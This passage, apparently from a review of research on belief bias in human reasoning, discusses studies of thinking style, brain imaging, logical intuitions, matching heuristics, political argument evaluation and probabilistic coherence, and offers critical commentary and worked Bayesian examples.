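Both traits were associated with better performance on conflict problems but had almost no association with performance on the others. When Trippas and colleagues analysed the two traits together, each predicted how well students distinguished valid from invalid arguments overall. Only style predicted how much students favoured believable conclusions and whether they reasoned better about unbelievable ones. The effects were modest, with the two traits together explaining about 10 percent of the variation in favouring believable conclusions and 6 percent of the variation in reasoning better about unbelievable ones.

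On this evidence, whether people override a belief may depend more on motivation than on capacity. However, the Cognitive Reflection Test measures more than thinking style. The sample sizes also suggest that the 2018 meta-analysis included these same students in its comparison of analytic and intuitive reasoners. If so, the two analyses are not independent evidence.

Individual belief bias scores can also be very unreliable. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, gave French students four pairs of syllogisms, each with one conflict problem and one no-conflict problem. Belief bias was strong in the group, but the internal consistency of the scores was −0.15, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. A student who showed the bias on one pair was no more likely to show it on another. Longer tests have been more reliable, but a weak correlation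 between ability and a short test of belief bias may mean only that the test is unreliable.

### Brain imaging

Goel and Dolan (2003) looked for the two kinds of processing in the brain. They scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood oxygen linked to neural activity. Earlier work had compared arguments about familiar things with arguments about letters, so differences in brain activity might have come from concrete versus abstract wording. Goel and Dolan compared material that people had beliefs about with material they had no beliefs about.

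Goel and Dolan found that reasoning with beliefs engaged the left temporal lobe, while reasoning without them engaged the parietal lobes on both sides. When belief and logic conflicted and people gave the logical answer, an area of the right lateral prefrontal cortex was active. When they went by belief instead, the active area was the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is lower down and nearer the middle of the brain. The researchers interpreted the right lateral activity as a sign that people were detecting the conflict and inhibiting their first answer.

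That interpretation goes well beyond the scans. The lateral prefrontal cortex is active in many demanding tasks, so activity there could reflect inhibition, effort, uncertainty or a harder problem. Goel and Dolan could not assign people at random to answer logically or by belief, so the activity may have accompanied success without causing it. The sample was also small, with fourteen people.

Later studies also found right prefrontal activity on conflict problems. In *The neural correlates of belief bias*, Rotello and Heit attribute this activity to the difference in how often people accept believable and unbelievable conclusions. If they are right, a shifting threshold could explain the imaging results without a separate logical system.

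### Instructions and training

If people fail to override their beliefs because they don't see the need to, telling them to reason logically should help. Newstead's and Evans's groups had mixed results when they tried explaining logical necessity more fully, perhaps partly because of participants' cognitive capacity. Thompson (2018) cites a 2010 study by Evans, Handley, Neilens and Over in which instructions to reason logically improved accuracy only among people with high cognitive capacity. This fits the standard account, since people who are given a reason to check the logic still need enough working memory to do it.

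Trippas tried the reverse with 66 people. He gave 32 the usual instructions about validity and told the other 34 to answer quickly, following their intuition and "gut feeling". With the usual instructions, believability raised acceptance by about 22 points and validity raised it by about 27. With the intuitive instructions, the effects were about 18 and 19 points. None of the differences between the groups was significant.

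Trippas suggested that people may go by gut feeling whatever the instructions. But many in the intuitive group probably had not followed the instruction, since the group still took almost 11 seconds per problem, compared with nearly 13 for the others. When he compared individuals, the slowest quarter distinguished valid from invalid arguments much better than the fastest quarter, and did so better with unbelievable conclusions than with believable ones. He had not planned this comparison, and people who took longer may have been more able as well as more motivated.

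Evidence on training is thinner, and neither of the two studies described here gave students a course in logic. Barston's extended instruction did not remove the interaction. Trippas, Thompson and Handley gave 45 students 16 practice problems with feedback, then asked them to judge simple conditional arguments, such as "if a child is happy, then it cries; a child is happy; so the child cries". Students asked to judge validity were right on 97 percent of no-conflict problems of this form and 73 percent of conflict problems. Feedback did not remove the bias, but the experiment had no group without practice, so it can't show whether feedback reduced it.

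People who do well on ability tests may also have learned more logical rules, which makes the studies of ability harder to interpret. Knowing that "all A are B" does not imply "all B are A" can help someone solve a conflict problem, but people who don't know it will still get most no-conflict problems right by going by belief. Differences in knowledge would produce the same pattern as differences in working memory, and may explain part of the education effect among older adults. De Neys assigned the memory load at random, which avoids this problem for the effect of load but not for the comparison between people with high and low capacity. A well-practised rule might also come to mind without effort, so a good reasoner could solve a conflict problem without any slow correction.

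## Evidence that logic is also fast

Two predictions of the standard account have not held up well. In that account, a person facing a conflict problem first thinks of the answer that fits their beliefs, and reaches the logical answer only by slow correction. This implies that someone who never begins the correction should see nothing wrong with the biased answer, and that validity should make no difference to someone who only has to say whether a conclusion is believable. Researchers disagree about whether the contrary results reflect an intuitive grasp of logic or something cruder.

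### Doubts about a biased answer

Researchers test whether biased people notice that something is wrong by comparing wrong answers to conflict problems with right answers to no-conflict problems. Both answers agree with belief, so someone unaware of the logic should give them equally quickly and confidently. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, cite several studies in which biased answers to conflict problems were slower and less confident. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, found a similar difference for valid arguments. Students were about 9 points less confident, on a 0-to-100 scale, when they wrongly rejected an unbelievable conclusion than when they rightly accepted a believable one.

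De Neys proposed in 2012 that people have logical intuitions, meaning that they know some simple rules well enough to sense automatically when an answer breaks them. If so, people who give biased answers would be sensing the conflict with logic but failing to suppress their belief.

However, the comparison does not show when the doubt arises. A person could work out the logic slowly, start to doubt the believable answer and give it anyway. Two other methods test the timing more directly.

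### Judging belief instead of logic

In 2011 Handley, Newstead and Trippas gave people very simple arguments and switched the question from one argument to the next. Half the time, people judged whether the conclusion was valid, and half the time whether it was believable. The task is modelled on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word while ignoring what the word says. People judging believability could ignore the premises, but they made more mistakes and took longer when validity pointed to the opposite answer.

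In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, Trippas and colleagues extended the method to harder arguments. In the first experiment, 45 students judged two kinds of conditional argument. One was modus ponens, the form of the earlier argument about the happy child who cries. The other was modus tollens, in which one reasons backwards: "if a child is happy, then it cries; a child laughs; so the child is sad". In the second experiment, 84 students judged simple syllogisms and complex ones, including the form used in 1983. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

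| Argument | Belief, no conflict | Belief, conflict | Validity, no conflict | Validity, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 93 | 63 | 97 | 73 |
| Modus tollens | 91 | 67 | 86 | 69 |
| Simple syllogisms | 87 | 73 | 90 | 72 |
| Complex syllogisms | 85 | 76 | 71 | 50 |

For every kind of argument, validity interfered with students' judgments of whether the conclusion was believable. With modus ponens, students who only had to judge believability were wrong on 37 percent of the problems where validity and believability conflicted. On these conflict problems, students judged validity more accurately than belief with modus ponens, about as accurately with the next two kinds of argument in order of complexity, and much less accurately with complex syllogisms.

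Trippas and colleagues also concluded that, with modus ponens, conflict interfered more with belief judgments than with validity judgments. Accuracy dropped by 30 points for belief and 24 for validity. But the gap was about as large with modus tollens, where they found no reliable difference. The modus ponens result reverses on the z scale used for d′, where the drops are about 1.1 for belief and 1.3 for validity. This calculation is rough because it uses pooled rates, but the claim seems to depend on the choice of scale, while the finding that validity affects belief judgments at all does not.

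It is less clear that students processed the logic quickly. They took more than four seconds on the conditional arguments and eight to twelve on the syllogisms. They had also read at least one premise before they learned which judgment to make.

The study by Purcell, Roberts and colleagues, *Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning*, has the same difficulty. They recorded the eyes of 38 students who judged 96 arguments, half for validity and half for believability. Conflict between logic and belief slowed the students' answers from about 1.00 to 1.16 seconds and increased the number of times they looked back and forth between the conclusion and the answer options from 1.2 to 1.6. It also tended to widen their pupils, a sign of mental effort. These effects appeared even when students gave the answer that agreed with belief. But the students saw each premise and then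 the conclusion for three seconds apiece before they learned which question to answer, so they had about nine seconds to work out the logic in case they needed it.

Experiments with a deadline provide better evidence of speed. In one of Thompson's 2018 experiments, 224 people judged by either stereotypes or statistics, half of them under a strict deadline. When the two conflicted, people with high cognitive capacity were better at following the statistics than the stereotype, with or without the deadline. A companion experiment with 112 people and no such deadline showed the same advantage for logic over belief. If these people reached the logical answer only by correcting a belief, judging by belief should have been easier.

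### A first answer and a second

Bago and De Neys used a method that Thompson's group developed, in which people answer each problem twice. People first give whatever answer comes to mind, then take as long as they like to give a second. On the standard account, a person who ends up with the right answer to a conflict problem should usually have started with the wrong one.

The four experiments had 419 participants, recruited online. Each person solved eight simple syllogisms and eight base-rate problems, half of them conflict problems. In a base-rate problem, a group might contain 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and participants judge whether a funny member of the group is more likely to be an accountant or a clown. This is a conflict problem because the stereotype suggests a clown even though accountants far outnumber clowns.

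In the first experiment, Bago and De Neys asked only for a quick first answer. In the second, people had to give that answer within three seconds after the conclusion appeared, which is about how long another group had needed just to read the question and click on an answer. In the third, they had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving the first answer. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots, which people now had to remember until they had given both answers. The table shows the results for the syllogisms that were conflict problems, as percentages of trials.

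| First answer, then final answer | Instructions only | Deadline | Dots | Deadline and dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 35 | 39 | 46 | 50 |
| Wrong, wrong | 55 | 50 | 43 | 43 |
| Wrong, right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Right, wrong | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

People rarely changed their answers. When their final answer was right, their first answer had also been right 88 percent of the time for syllogisms and 75 percent of the time for base-rate problems. People did sometimes correct a wrong first answer, the process central to the standard account, but these corrections produced only a small share of the right answers.

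Neither the deadline nor the dots made correct first answers less common. This is surprising because remembering dots had lowered accuracy on similar syllogisms in De Neys's earlier experiment. He had assigned people to groups at random, whereas the groups here came from separate experiments, so the apparent improvement when people had to remember dots may reflect differences between the samples. Bago and De Neys also discarded trials on which people missed the deadline or forgot the dots, about 17 percent of trials in the last experiment.

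Guessing is a more serious concern. Bago and De Neys argued against it partly because first answers were much more accurate on no-conflict problems. That shows that not everyone guessed all the time, but many people may still have guessed on some problems. On the syllogisms, about 46 percent of first answers were right on conflict problems and 77 percent on no-conflict problems. If people only went by belief or guessed, these figures would add up to 100, because going by belief raises accuracy on no-conflict problems as much as it lowers it on conflict problems. They add up to 123, so validity, or something correlated with it, influenced the first answers.

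But the figures also fit a simple model in which people follow logic on 23 percent of problems, go by belief on 31 percent and guess on the remaining 45 percent or so. If so, about half of the right first answers to conflict problems were guesses. A person who guesses correctly and keeps the answer also counts as right from the start, so the 88 percent figure probably overstates how often people intuit the logic.

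Bago and De Neys pointed out that people tended to show the same pattern across problems, which guessers should not do. On average, people showed their most common pattern on 74 percent of the conflict syllogisms, but someone who guessed on four problems and never changed an answer would average 69 percent. Stronger evidence is that about 35 percent of people showed the same pattern on every problem, compared with 13 percent expected from such guessing. So some people answered consistently, but the average is a poor guide to how many.

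### Two replacements for the standard account

Handley and Trippas proposed a parallel-processing model, in which people begin evaluating an argument's logic and its conclusion's believability at the same time. How long each evaluation takes depends on its complexity. For modus ponens, people can reach the logical answer before they finish judging whether the conclusion is believable, so the logical answer interferes with the belief judgment. For a complex syllogism, they usually judge believability first, and that judgment interferes with their evaluation of the logic. In this model, belief bias persists because many arguments are harder to evaluate than their conclusions.

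In the hybrid model favoured by Bago and De Neys, Type 1 processing produces both a belief-based intuition and a logical one. The stronger one becomes the first answer, and the person feels more doubt when the two intuitions are close in strength. If, for example, the belief-based intuition has a strength of 8 and the logical one 3, the person gives the biased answer with little doubt and moves on. If the strengths are 6 and 5, the first answer is still biased, but the person is more likely to stop and reconsider. Bias persists because belief often produces the much stronger intuition, which leaves little reason to start Type 2 processing.

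The confidence ratings fit this model fairly well. People who changed an answer had been much less confident in it at first. Compared with people who were right both times on a no-conflict problem, those who switched from right to wrong on a syllogism had been about 25 points less confident, while those who were right both times on a conflict problem were only about 5 points less confident. Among those who were wrong both times, the drop in confidence was significant for base-rate problems but not for syllogisms (p = .067). The evidence that consistently biased people sense a conflict is weakest on the task most relevant to belief bias.

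The hybrid model is also hard to test, because researchers usually infer the strength of an intuition from the answers and confidence ratings it is supposed to explain. The parallel-processing model is less open to this objection because Trippas and colleagues chose their simple and complex syllogisms in advance, using theories of reasoning and earlier data on difficulty.

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) made a broader case against the standard account. He objected to what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that intuition cannot produce some answers. This assumption makes it hard to explain why people ever switch to deliberate thinking. If only deliberation can produce the logical answer, a person who has not yet deliberated has no conflicting answer to prompt them to start. Two competing intuitions could provide that conflict.

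More recently, Beucler (2026) suggested that sound reasoners may differ from others mainly in having correct intuitions, rather than in being good at correcting wrong ones, and extended the question to research on creativity. The idea is plausible for rules that people have practised a lot, but it assumes that the intuitions in these experiments come from logic.

### Matching words

In most of the experiments with modus ponens, people could reach the same answers by an easier method than logical reasoning. In the argument about the happy child, the valid conclusion is that the child cries, and the invalid one is that the child laughs. A person can tell them apart by noticing that "cries" also appears in the first premise, whereas the invalid conclusion contradicts that premise. Critics call this method a matching heuristic.

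To separate matching from logic, Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, also used arguments that match but are invalid. In one, the premises are that if John is hungry, then he has eaten too little, and that John has eaten too little. The conclusion is that John is hungry. This doesn't follow, because the first premise allows him to have eaten too little without being hungry. Another version concludes that John is full, which also doesn't follow and doesn't match. A person with an accurate sense of logic should treat these two arguments alike.

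In the first experiment, 202 students judged arguments for validity or believability before and after a short logic course. The course taught them why two forms of conditional argument are valid and two tempting forms are not. The table shows how many percentage points more often students accepted a conclusion when it matched.

| Judgment | Form of argument | Before the course | After the course |
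|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Matching version is valid | 81 | 78 |
| Validity | Neither version is valid | 81 | 50 |
| Believability | Matching version is valid | 48 | 59 |
| Believability | Neither version is valid | 46 | 37 |

Before the course, matching affected belief judgments almost equally whether the matching argument was valid or invalid. This is strong evidence that an accurate sense of validity was not interfering with those judgments.

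The effect of the course is harder to interpret. The course reduced the influence of matching on validity judgments of the invalid forms by 31 points, but on belief judgments by only 9 (95 percent interval −5 to 23). Ghasemi and colleagues concluded that belief judgments do not draw on logic. But the students may not have learned the rules well enough to apply them intuitively. On a test at the end of the course, they were right about the two tempting forms only 54 and 52 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

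The results before the course also have possible explanations other than matching. Some students may have taken "if" to mean "if and only if", much as people in the conversion model reverse "all A are B". They would then have been reasoning correctly from a misread premise. Kosourikhina and Handley also mention that people may picture only the most obvious situation described by the premise, or may accept a conclusion because the premises make it probable.

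*Illusory intuitive inferences* (2023) also supports the matching explanation. It reports the usual conflict effects when matching favored the logical answer, reversed effects when matching favored the other answer, and no effects when there was nothing to match.

Similar doubts apply to experiments in which people who aren't asked to judge validity still like valid conclusions more than invalid ones, or see them as brighter. *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?* (Meyer-Grant, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) replicated the effect on liking in five preregistered experiments, but the effect disappeared after controlling for surface features. The paper also found signs that people deliberately used these features to decide what to like. Kosourikhina and Handley cite other studies in which people with less available working memory showed weaker effects, which would be odd if the effects came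 from Type 1 processing.

Studies of conflict detection can go wrong in the same way. Researchers class the invalid argument about roses and petals as a conflict problem, but a person who thinks it valid experiences no conflict, because the conclusion is also believable. That person should instead experience conflict when an argument of the same form has an absurd conclusion, which researchers class as a no-conflict problem.

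Kosourikhina and Handley tested this idea with 94 students in the first of two experiments. On valid arguments, average confidence was lower for conflict problems than for no-conflict problems (69 versus 76), as usual. On invalid arguments, it was higher for conflict problems (72 versus 66). In a separate task with nonsense words and a seven-second limit, students accepted 73 percent of valid arguments and 66 percent of invalid ones. Many of them apparently found the invalid forms as convincing as the valid ones.

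Kosourikhina and Handley also report that the reversal disappears if they treat the invalid arguments as valid. This adds little, because relabelling only reverses the order in which the same two averages are compared. Their data also suggest another explanation, which is that students were especially confident when they accepted a believable conclusion, and about equally unsure when they rejected a believable conclusion or when they accepted or rejected an unbelievable one. That pattern would produce the usual effect on valid arguments and the reversed effect on invalid ones even if students had no intuition about logic. So it is risky to treat hesitation over a conflict problem as a sign that someone has sensed the correct answer.

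These criticisms only partly support the standard account, because something other than belief still influences quick answers and belief judgments, and it often favours the logical answer. But on simple problems, an intuition that favours valid arguments may also favour invalid ones that resemble them.

### Counterexamples that come to mind

Matching does not explain every case either. The argument about petals has the same form as "all dogs have legs; cats have legs; therefore cats are dogs", but few people need to deliberate to reject the second. *Implicit cues to logic?* (Bergeron, Gagnon-St-Pierre and Markovits, 2025) proposes that people intuitively reject the conclusion of such an argument if they quickly think of an alternative, and otherwise accept it. For the argument about dogs, an alternative is anything else that has legs.

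They tested this in two studies, each with 100 people, using only arguments of this invalid form. The first premise brought few alternatives to mind in the first study ("all animals have legs") and many in the second ("all dogs have legs"). The table gives the average time people took when their answer agreed with belief.

| Alternatives | Rejecting an unbelievable conclusion | Accepting a believable conclusion |
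|---|---|---|
| Few | 10.1 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| Many | 7.8 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

When alternatives were scarce, people were slower to reject an unbelievable conclusion, the reversal that Kosourikhina and Handley found. When alternatives were plentiful, people were slower to accept a believable one, as the theory of logical intuitions predicts. They were also less confident wherever they were slower. Neither matching nor a fixed intuition about the form of the argument predicts both results, because the form was the same throughout.

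This may also explain why studies of conflict detection disagree, since the examples in one study may suggest more alternatives than those in another. But the evidence is preliminary. Bergeron and colleagues presented it as a poster. Different people saw the two sets of arguments, which also differed in content. Participants had no deadline, and their average times of eight to eleven seconds were long enough for a deliberate search.

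### Harder inferences

Even supporters of logical intuitions expect people to have them only for well-practiced rules. Ricco, Von Monteza and colleagues (2025), in *Inference complexity and the logic bias effect in conditional reasoning*, looked for this limit in two experiments with college students. They used the instruction-switching task with modus ponens and modus tollens, and varied whether the conclusion had its normal wording or a contrary one. They measured what they call logic bias, or how much more validity interferes with belief judgments than belief interferes with validity judgments.

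Logic bias weakened as the inferences got harder. This agrees with the parallel-processing model and suggests that intuitive logic is limited even for everyday inferences. Most of the syllogisms in the classic experiments on belief bias are considerably harder than modus ponens, so fast logic would do little to reduce belief bias on those problems.

Ricco and colleagues also found more logic bias in people with a more analytical thinking style but less in people with greater working memory capacity. The second result is hard to reconcile with Thompson's finding that high-capacity people follow logic more easily than belief. One possible explanation is that greater capacity makes the logical answer come to mind faster, which increases logic bias, but also makes that answer easier to ignore when judging belief, which reduces it.

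## Everyday arguments, where prior belief can be good evidence

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to accept the premises, however odd, and judge only what followed from them. Readers of a newspaper column or a social media post get no such instructions. The premises may be false, and the writer may have left out inconvenient evidence. The argument is almost never valid in the strict sense, because even strong evidence about climate change or gun control leaves some doubt. Psychologists call such arguments informal. To judge one, a reader has to consider both whether the reasons are true and how far they support the conclusion, and the reader's prior beliefs may be relevant.

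### The Argument Evaluation Test

*Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016) describes an influential test of informal reasoning that Stanovich and West published in 1997. People gave their opinions on 23 topics. They also read short exchanges in which someone makes an argument, a critic replies and the first person answers the critic. They rated the quality of that last answer, and experts rated the same answers. For each person, Stanovich and West then estimated how closely the ratings followed the experts' ratings and how closely they followed the person's own opinions.

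Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, found that people's opinions and the quality of the arguments both affected their ratings, but opinions were the stronger predictor. People who followed the experts more closely were less influenced by their own opinions. Some of this relationship may come from the method, because ratings that closely follow one influence leave less variation for another to explain.

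The standard of quality is also weaker than validity, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Stanovich and West chose the strength of each argument by intuition and had eight philosophers confirm it, but the philosophers' own political opinions could have affected their judgments.

In *Belief bias in informal reasoning* (2012), Thompson and Evans replicated the main pattern. They also found, as Wolfe and Kurby report, that people's belief bias in formal reasoning did not predict their belief bias with informal arguments. The two biases may have different causes, or the measures may have been unreliable, as Berthet found with a short test of belief bias.

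### Judging only whether a reason is relevant

Ratings of an argument's quality can reflect several things at once, including whether the reason is plausible and whether the argument deals with objections. Wolfe and Kurby had students judge only whether the reason supported the claim. The students read one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence, and marked each one "acceptable" if the reason gave support or "flawed" if it did not. One acceptable argument was that spanking is ineffective because families who spank young children end up spanking them just as often later. A flawed one was that television violence causes real violence because children often comment on violent shows while watching them.

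The students had rated their belief in the two claims early in the semester, and the experiments included people from both sides, so the same sentence was believable to some and unbelievable to others. This is an advantage over the classic syllogism experiments, in which believable and unbelievable conclusions are different sentences and may differ in other ways.

Three experiments, with 40, 118 and 173 students, had similar results. Students had a lower response threshold when they agreed with a claim, so they accepted more arguments for it whether or not the reason was relevant. Their ability to tell relevant reasons from irrelevant ones, measured by d′, did not differ reliably between claims they believed and claims they disbelieved. The second experiment also included students with no firm opinion, who were no better at this than the others.

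In the third experiment, the students also answered 18 questions from the Law School Admission Test. Those with higher scores were better at telling relevant reasons from irrelevant ones (correlations between .21 and .29), but there was no clear sign that belief moved their thresholds less. One possible exception was the arguments in favour of spanking, for which students who were better at telling the reasons apart showed less bias in both the second and third experiments. There was no such relationship for the other three sets of arguments.

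Wolfe and Kurby suggest that people scrutinize claims more when they disbelieve them. If that meant checking the reasons more carefully, people should have been better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they disbelieved the claim, but they were not. The results fit better with people demanding more from arguments they disagree with. The experiments covered only two topics and used one-sentence arguments, so they could not show how people judge longer ones.

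### Political arguments

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2025) used arguments more like those people read online. In three experiments, American participants rated eight political claims on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". The claims included that abortion should be legal, that private prisons are not well run, that further gun control laws are unnecessary and that cancel culture is bad for society. Participants also rated one argument for or against each claim on a six-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good".

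According to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), the good arguments contained statistical or causal evidence, such as a comparison of gun homicide rates in the United States and 22 other rich countries. The bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, 49 other people compared the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

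In the first experiment, participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but whether they agreed with the argument made roughly three times as much difference. The ratio was about 2.5 in an earlier version of the work. Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think those beliefs were supposed to matter, so half the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments first, but the order had no apparent effect.

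In their third experiment, Deans-Browne and colleagues compared two kinds of bad argument, appeals to authority and inconsistent arguments, using 152 Americans and arguments of 75 words each. The appeals to authority used the real opinions of politicians, celebrities and organisations, such as President Biden's support for abortion rights. The inconsistent arguments placed evidence against the conclusion between two pieces of evidence for it. In one, the reasons for keeping abortion legal were that it is safe and that it protects women's autonomy, but between them was the claim that it encourages people to treat human lives as disposable.

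Participants preferred the inconsistent arguments to the appeals to authority. Deans-Browne and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that readers overlook inconsistencies when the pieces of evidence are strong. Some readers may also have taken the opposing evidence as a concession to the other side, which can make an argument seem fairer. It is also sensible to give little weight to a president's opinion on whether abortion should be legal, since being president doesn't make someone an expert on the question.

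In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) again compared good and inconsistent arguments, in an experiment with 112 people. The table shows each effect in points on the six-point scale. The effect of belief is the difference between people at opposite ends of the belief scale.

| Experiment | Kinds of argument compared | Effect of quality | Effect of belief |
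|---|---|---|---|
| Deans-Browne and colleagues, 152 people | Good and authority-based | 1.45 | 1.95 |
| The same | Good and inconsistent | 0.79 | 1.95 |
| Memory experiment, 112 people | Good and inconsistent | 0.68 | 1.20 |

Belief had the larger effect in every comparison, but the ratio depends on the materials. If the bad arguments had been gibberish, quality would probably have mattered more than belief. The belief effect is also the difference between the two most extreme groups of people. In the 2024 experiment, one step on the belief scale changed ratings by only about a third of a point, so it took between four and five steps to equal the difference between a good argument and an appeal to authority.

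The memory experiment tested one explanation for the effect of belief. When people read an argument they agree with, they might recall other evidence for its conclusion and credit that evidence to the argument. If so, they should be more likely to recognise statements that fit their beliefs, including statements the argument never contained. A surprise memory test did not show this pattern consistently. Beliefs seemed to influence memory only when the test was difficult, so the explanation probably does not account for the ratings.

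In the third of the 2025 experiments, the inconsistent arguments for the left-leaning and right-leaning conclusions on a topic used essentially the same sentences in a different order. Hedrih reports that left-leaning participants rated the left-leaning version higher, and right-leaning participants rated the right-leaning version higher. The difference can't be due to one side's arguments containing better evidence. It could still be reasonable, because someone who finds the left-leaning sentences more credible should think that the evidence as a whole supports the left-leaning conclusion.

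The effect also appears outside American politics. In two experiments with 840 British adults, reported in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found that people favourable toward immigrants gave higher ratings to arguments on the immigrants' side, while people opposed gave higher ratings to arguments against.

### Discrimination and strength of belief

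It is less clear whether belief affects how well people tell good everyday arguments from bad ones. On the rating scale, argument quality had about the same effect whatever people believed. In the 2024 experiment, neither test for a difference came close to significance (p = .651 and .901). But in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, presented at a conference in 2023, Deans-Browne and Singmann applied signal detection analysis to the same kind of data. They divided the ratings into "good" and "bad" and found that discrimination increased with the strength of people's beliefs. They had not expected this, because in experiments with syllogisms, people sometimes discriminate worse when the conclusion is believable.

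The two analyses can give different results for the same reason that raw percentages and d′ can give different results for the logic-by-belief interaction. Suppose people with weak beliefs rate 60 percent of good arguments and 40 percent of bad ones as good, while people with strong beliefs rate 95 percent of good arguments and 75 percent of bad ones as good. The difference is 20 percentage points in both groups, but d′ is about 0.5 in the first and 1.0 in the second.

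Switching to signal detection makes an interaction appear here, whereas with syllogisms it could make one disappear. Neither analysis is clearly right. The analysis of raw ratings assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal, while the signal detection analysis assumes bell curves and discards the differences between some ratings, such as 4 and 6. Wolfe and Kurby also used d′ and found no difference, so the evidence that strong beliefs improve discrimination is weak. The effect of belief on the threshold is much better established.

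### Why a believable conclusion can count in an argument's favour

There is a good defence of rating arguments partly by their conclusions. A sound argument always has a true conclusion and a flawed one may not, so whether the conclusion is true is evidence about whether the argument is sound.

Suppose half of all arguments are sound, and flawed arguments reach a true conclusion half the time. Then 100 arguments would divide as follows.

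| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50 | 0 |
| Flawed | 25 | 25 |

Two-thirds of the arguments with true conclusions are sound, and none with false conclusions are. To estimate the chance that an argument is sound before examining it, a judge should therefore multiply two-thirds by the probability that its conclusion is true. The result is 63 percent if the judge is 95 percent sure of the conclusion, and 3 percent if the judge is only 5 percent sure.

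Both judges should then examine the argument. Suppose they use a check that 90 percent of sound arguments and 10 percent of flawed ones pass, whether or not their conclusions are true. Bayes's rule, the standard method of revising probabilities given evidence, gives these chances that the argument is sound.

| Confidence in the conclusion | Before the check (%) | If it passes (%) | If it fails (%) |
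|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 63 | 94 | 16 |
| 5 percent | 3 | 24 | 0.4 |

The judges use the same check and respond to it correctly, but they still disagree about an argument that passes. If each calls an argument sound when the chance that it is sound is above 50 percent, the first will accept this argument and the second will reject it.

In signal detection terms, the second judge has a higher response threshold but the same discrimination. Wolfe and Kurby found this pattern, and many researchers now think it explains most belief bias with syllogisms. Whether a shift in the threshold is irrational therefore depends on what the experimenter asked people to judge.

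Belief is somewhat weaker evidence about everyday arguments, because good evidence sometimes points to a false conclusion. If good arguments reach a true conclusion 90 percent of the time instead of always, and the rest of the example stays the same, the two judges' initial ratings become 62 and 19 percent. The gap between them falls from 60 points to 43.

That is still a large gap. The belief effect of 1.95 points in the 2024 experiment is 39 percent of the rating scale's range. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a rating of argument quality is not a probability of soundness. But the example shows that a large effect of belief does not prove that people are reasoning badly. The paper on the memory experiment cites a more general Bayesian model, from Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in which prior belief should have a sizeable effect on how good an argument seems.

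### Granting the premises

The defence works for questions about whether an argument is sound or its conclusion is true, but not for questions about validity when the judge has agreed to grant the premises. The conclusion that all haystacks are typewriters is absurd, but so are the premises about catfish. One would expect false premises to lead to a false conclusion, so the absurdity is no sign of an error in the reasoning.

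An absurd conclusion can reveal a bad inference when the premises are known to be true. If a mathematician seems to have proved from accepted axioms that 1 equals 2, one of the steps must be wrong. In the 1983 experiments, however, the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions had at least one false premise, so the conclusions were not evidence of a bad inference. The students also had all the information they needed to decide whether each conclusion followed. The defence may explain why they habitually consulted their beliefs, but it does not make their answers correct.

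Wolfe and Kurby set a task in between, asking students to judge whether a reason supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. Participants in the memory experiment likewise rated how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Relying on prior belief is harder to defend here than in judgments of soundness. True claims probably have more good reasons available than false ones, so someone who can't tell whether a reason is relevant might do slightly better by considering how believable the claim is. But a reason about children commenting on television shows is irrelevant to a claim about television violence, whether or not one believes the claim.

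### Belief bias with uncertain premises

Some psychologists object to telling people to assume the premises. In *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, Evans, Thompson and Over (2015) argue that most everyday and scientific inferences start from beliefs that people hold with more or less confidence. They recommend asking people how probable the premises and the conclusion are, and judging the answers by probability theory.

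One standard for these answers is coherence, which Cruz (2022), in *Measuring coherence in reasoning*, defines as logical consistency extended from truth and falsity to probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain, and a 90 percent chance that a match will be cancelled if it rains. Their estimate of the chance of cancellation is coherent if it is between 72 and 92 percent. The minimum is the chance that it rains and the match is cancelled, which is 90 percent of 80 percent. The maximum adds the 20 percent chance of a dry day, when the match might be cancelled for some other reason.

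If the person thought that rain would lead to cancellation only 30 percent of the time, the coherent range would be 24 to 44 percent. A less believable premise should therefore reduce confidence in the conclusion. In an experiment where people were told to assume the premise, this reduced confidence would count as belief bias, but by the standards of probability it would be a mistake not to reduce it.

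Cruz, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, tested how much bias remains by this standard. They gave people conditional arguments with believable or unbelievable premises. For most of the arguments, people's answers were coherent more often than expected by chance, whether or not the premises were believable. When people were incoherent, they most often had too little confidence in arguments with unbelievable premises. In the last example, this would mean giving the cancellation a probability below 24 percent.

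People therefore still seem to show some belief bias, in that they doubt arguments from unlikely premises too much. It is hard to say how much bias remains, because Cruz and colleagues published their results as a short abstract without figures. Beating chance is also a low standard, since a person who picked a number at random would be coherent about 20 percent of the time in both versions of the example. The experiment also varied how believable the premises were, whereas the classic experiments varied the conclusion.

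Cruz and colleagues concluded that belief bias does not require two reasoning processes, one for logic and one for belief. Their results fit that view but do not rule out two processes, since a coherent answer could come from quick intuition, slow calculation or both.

### Counting a belief twice

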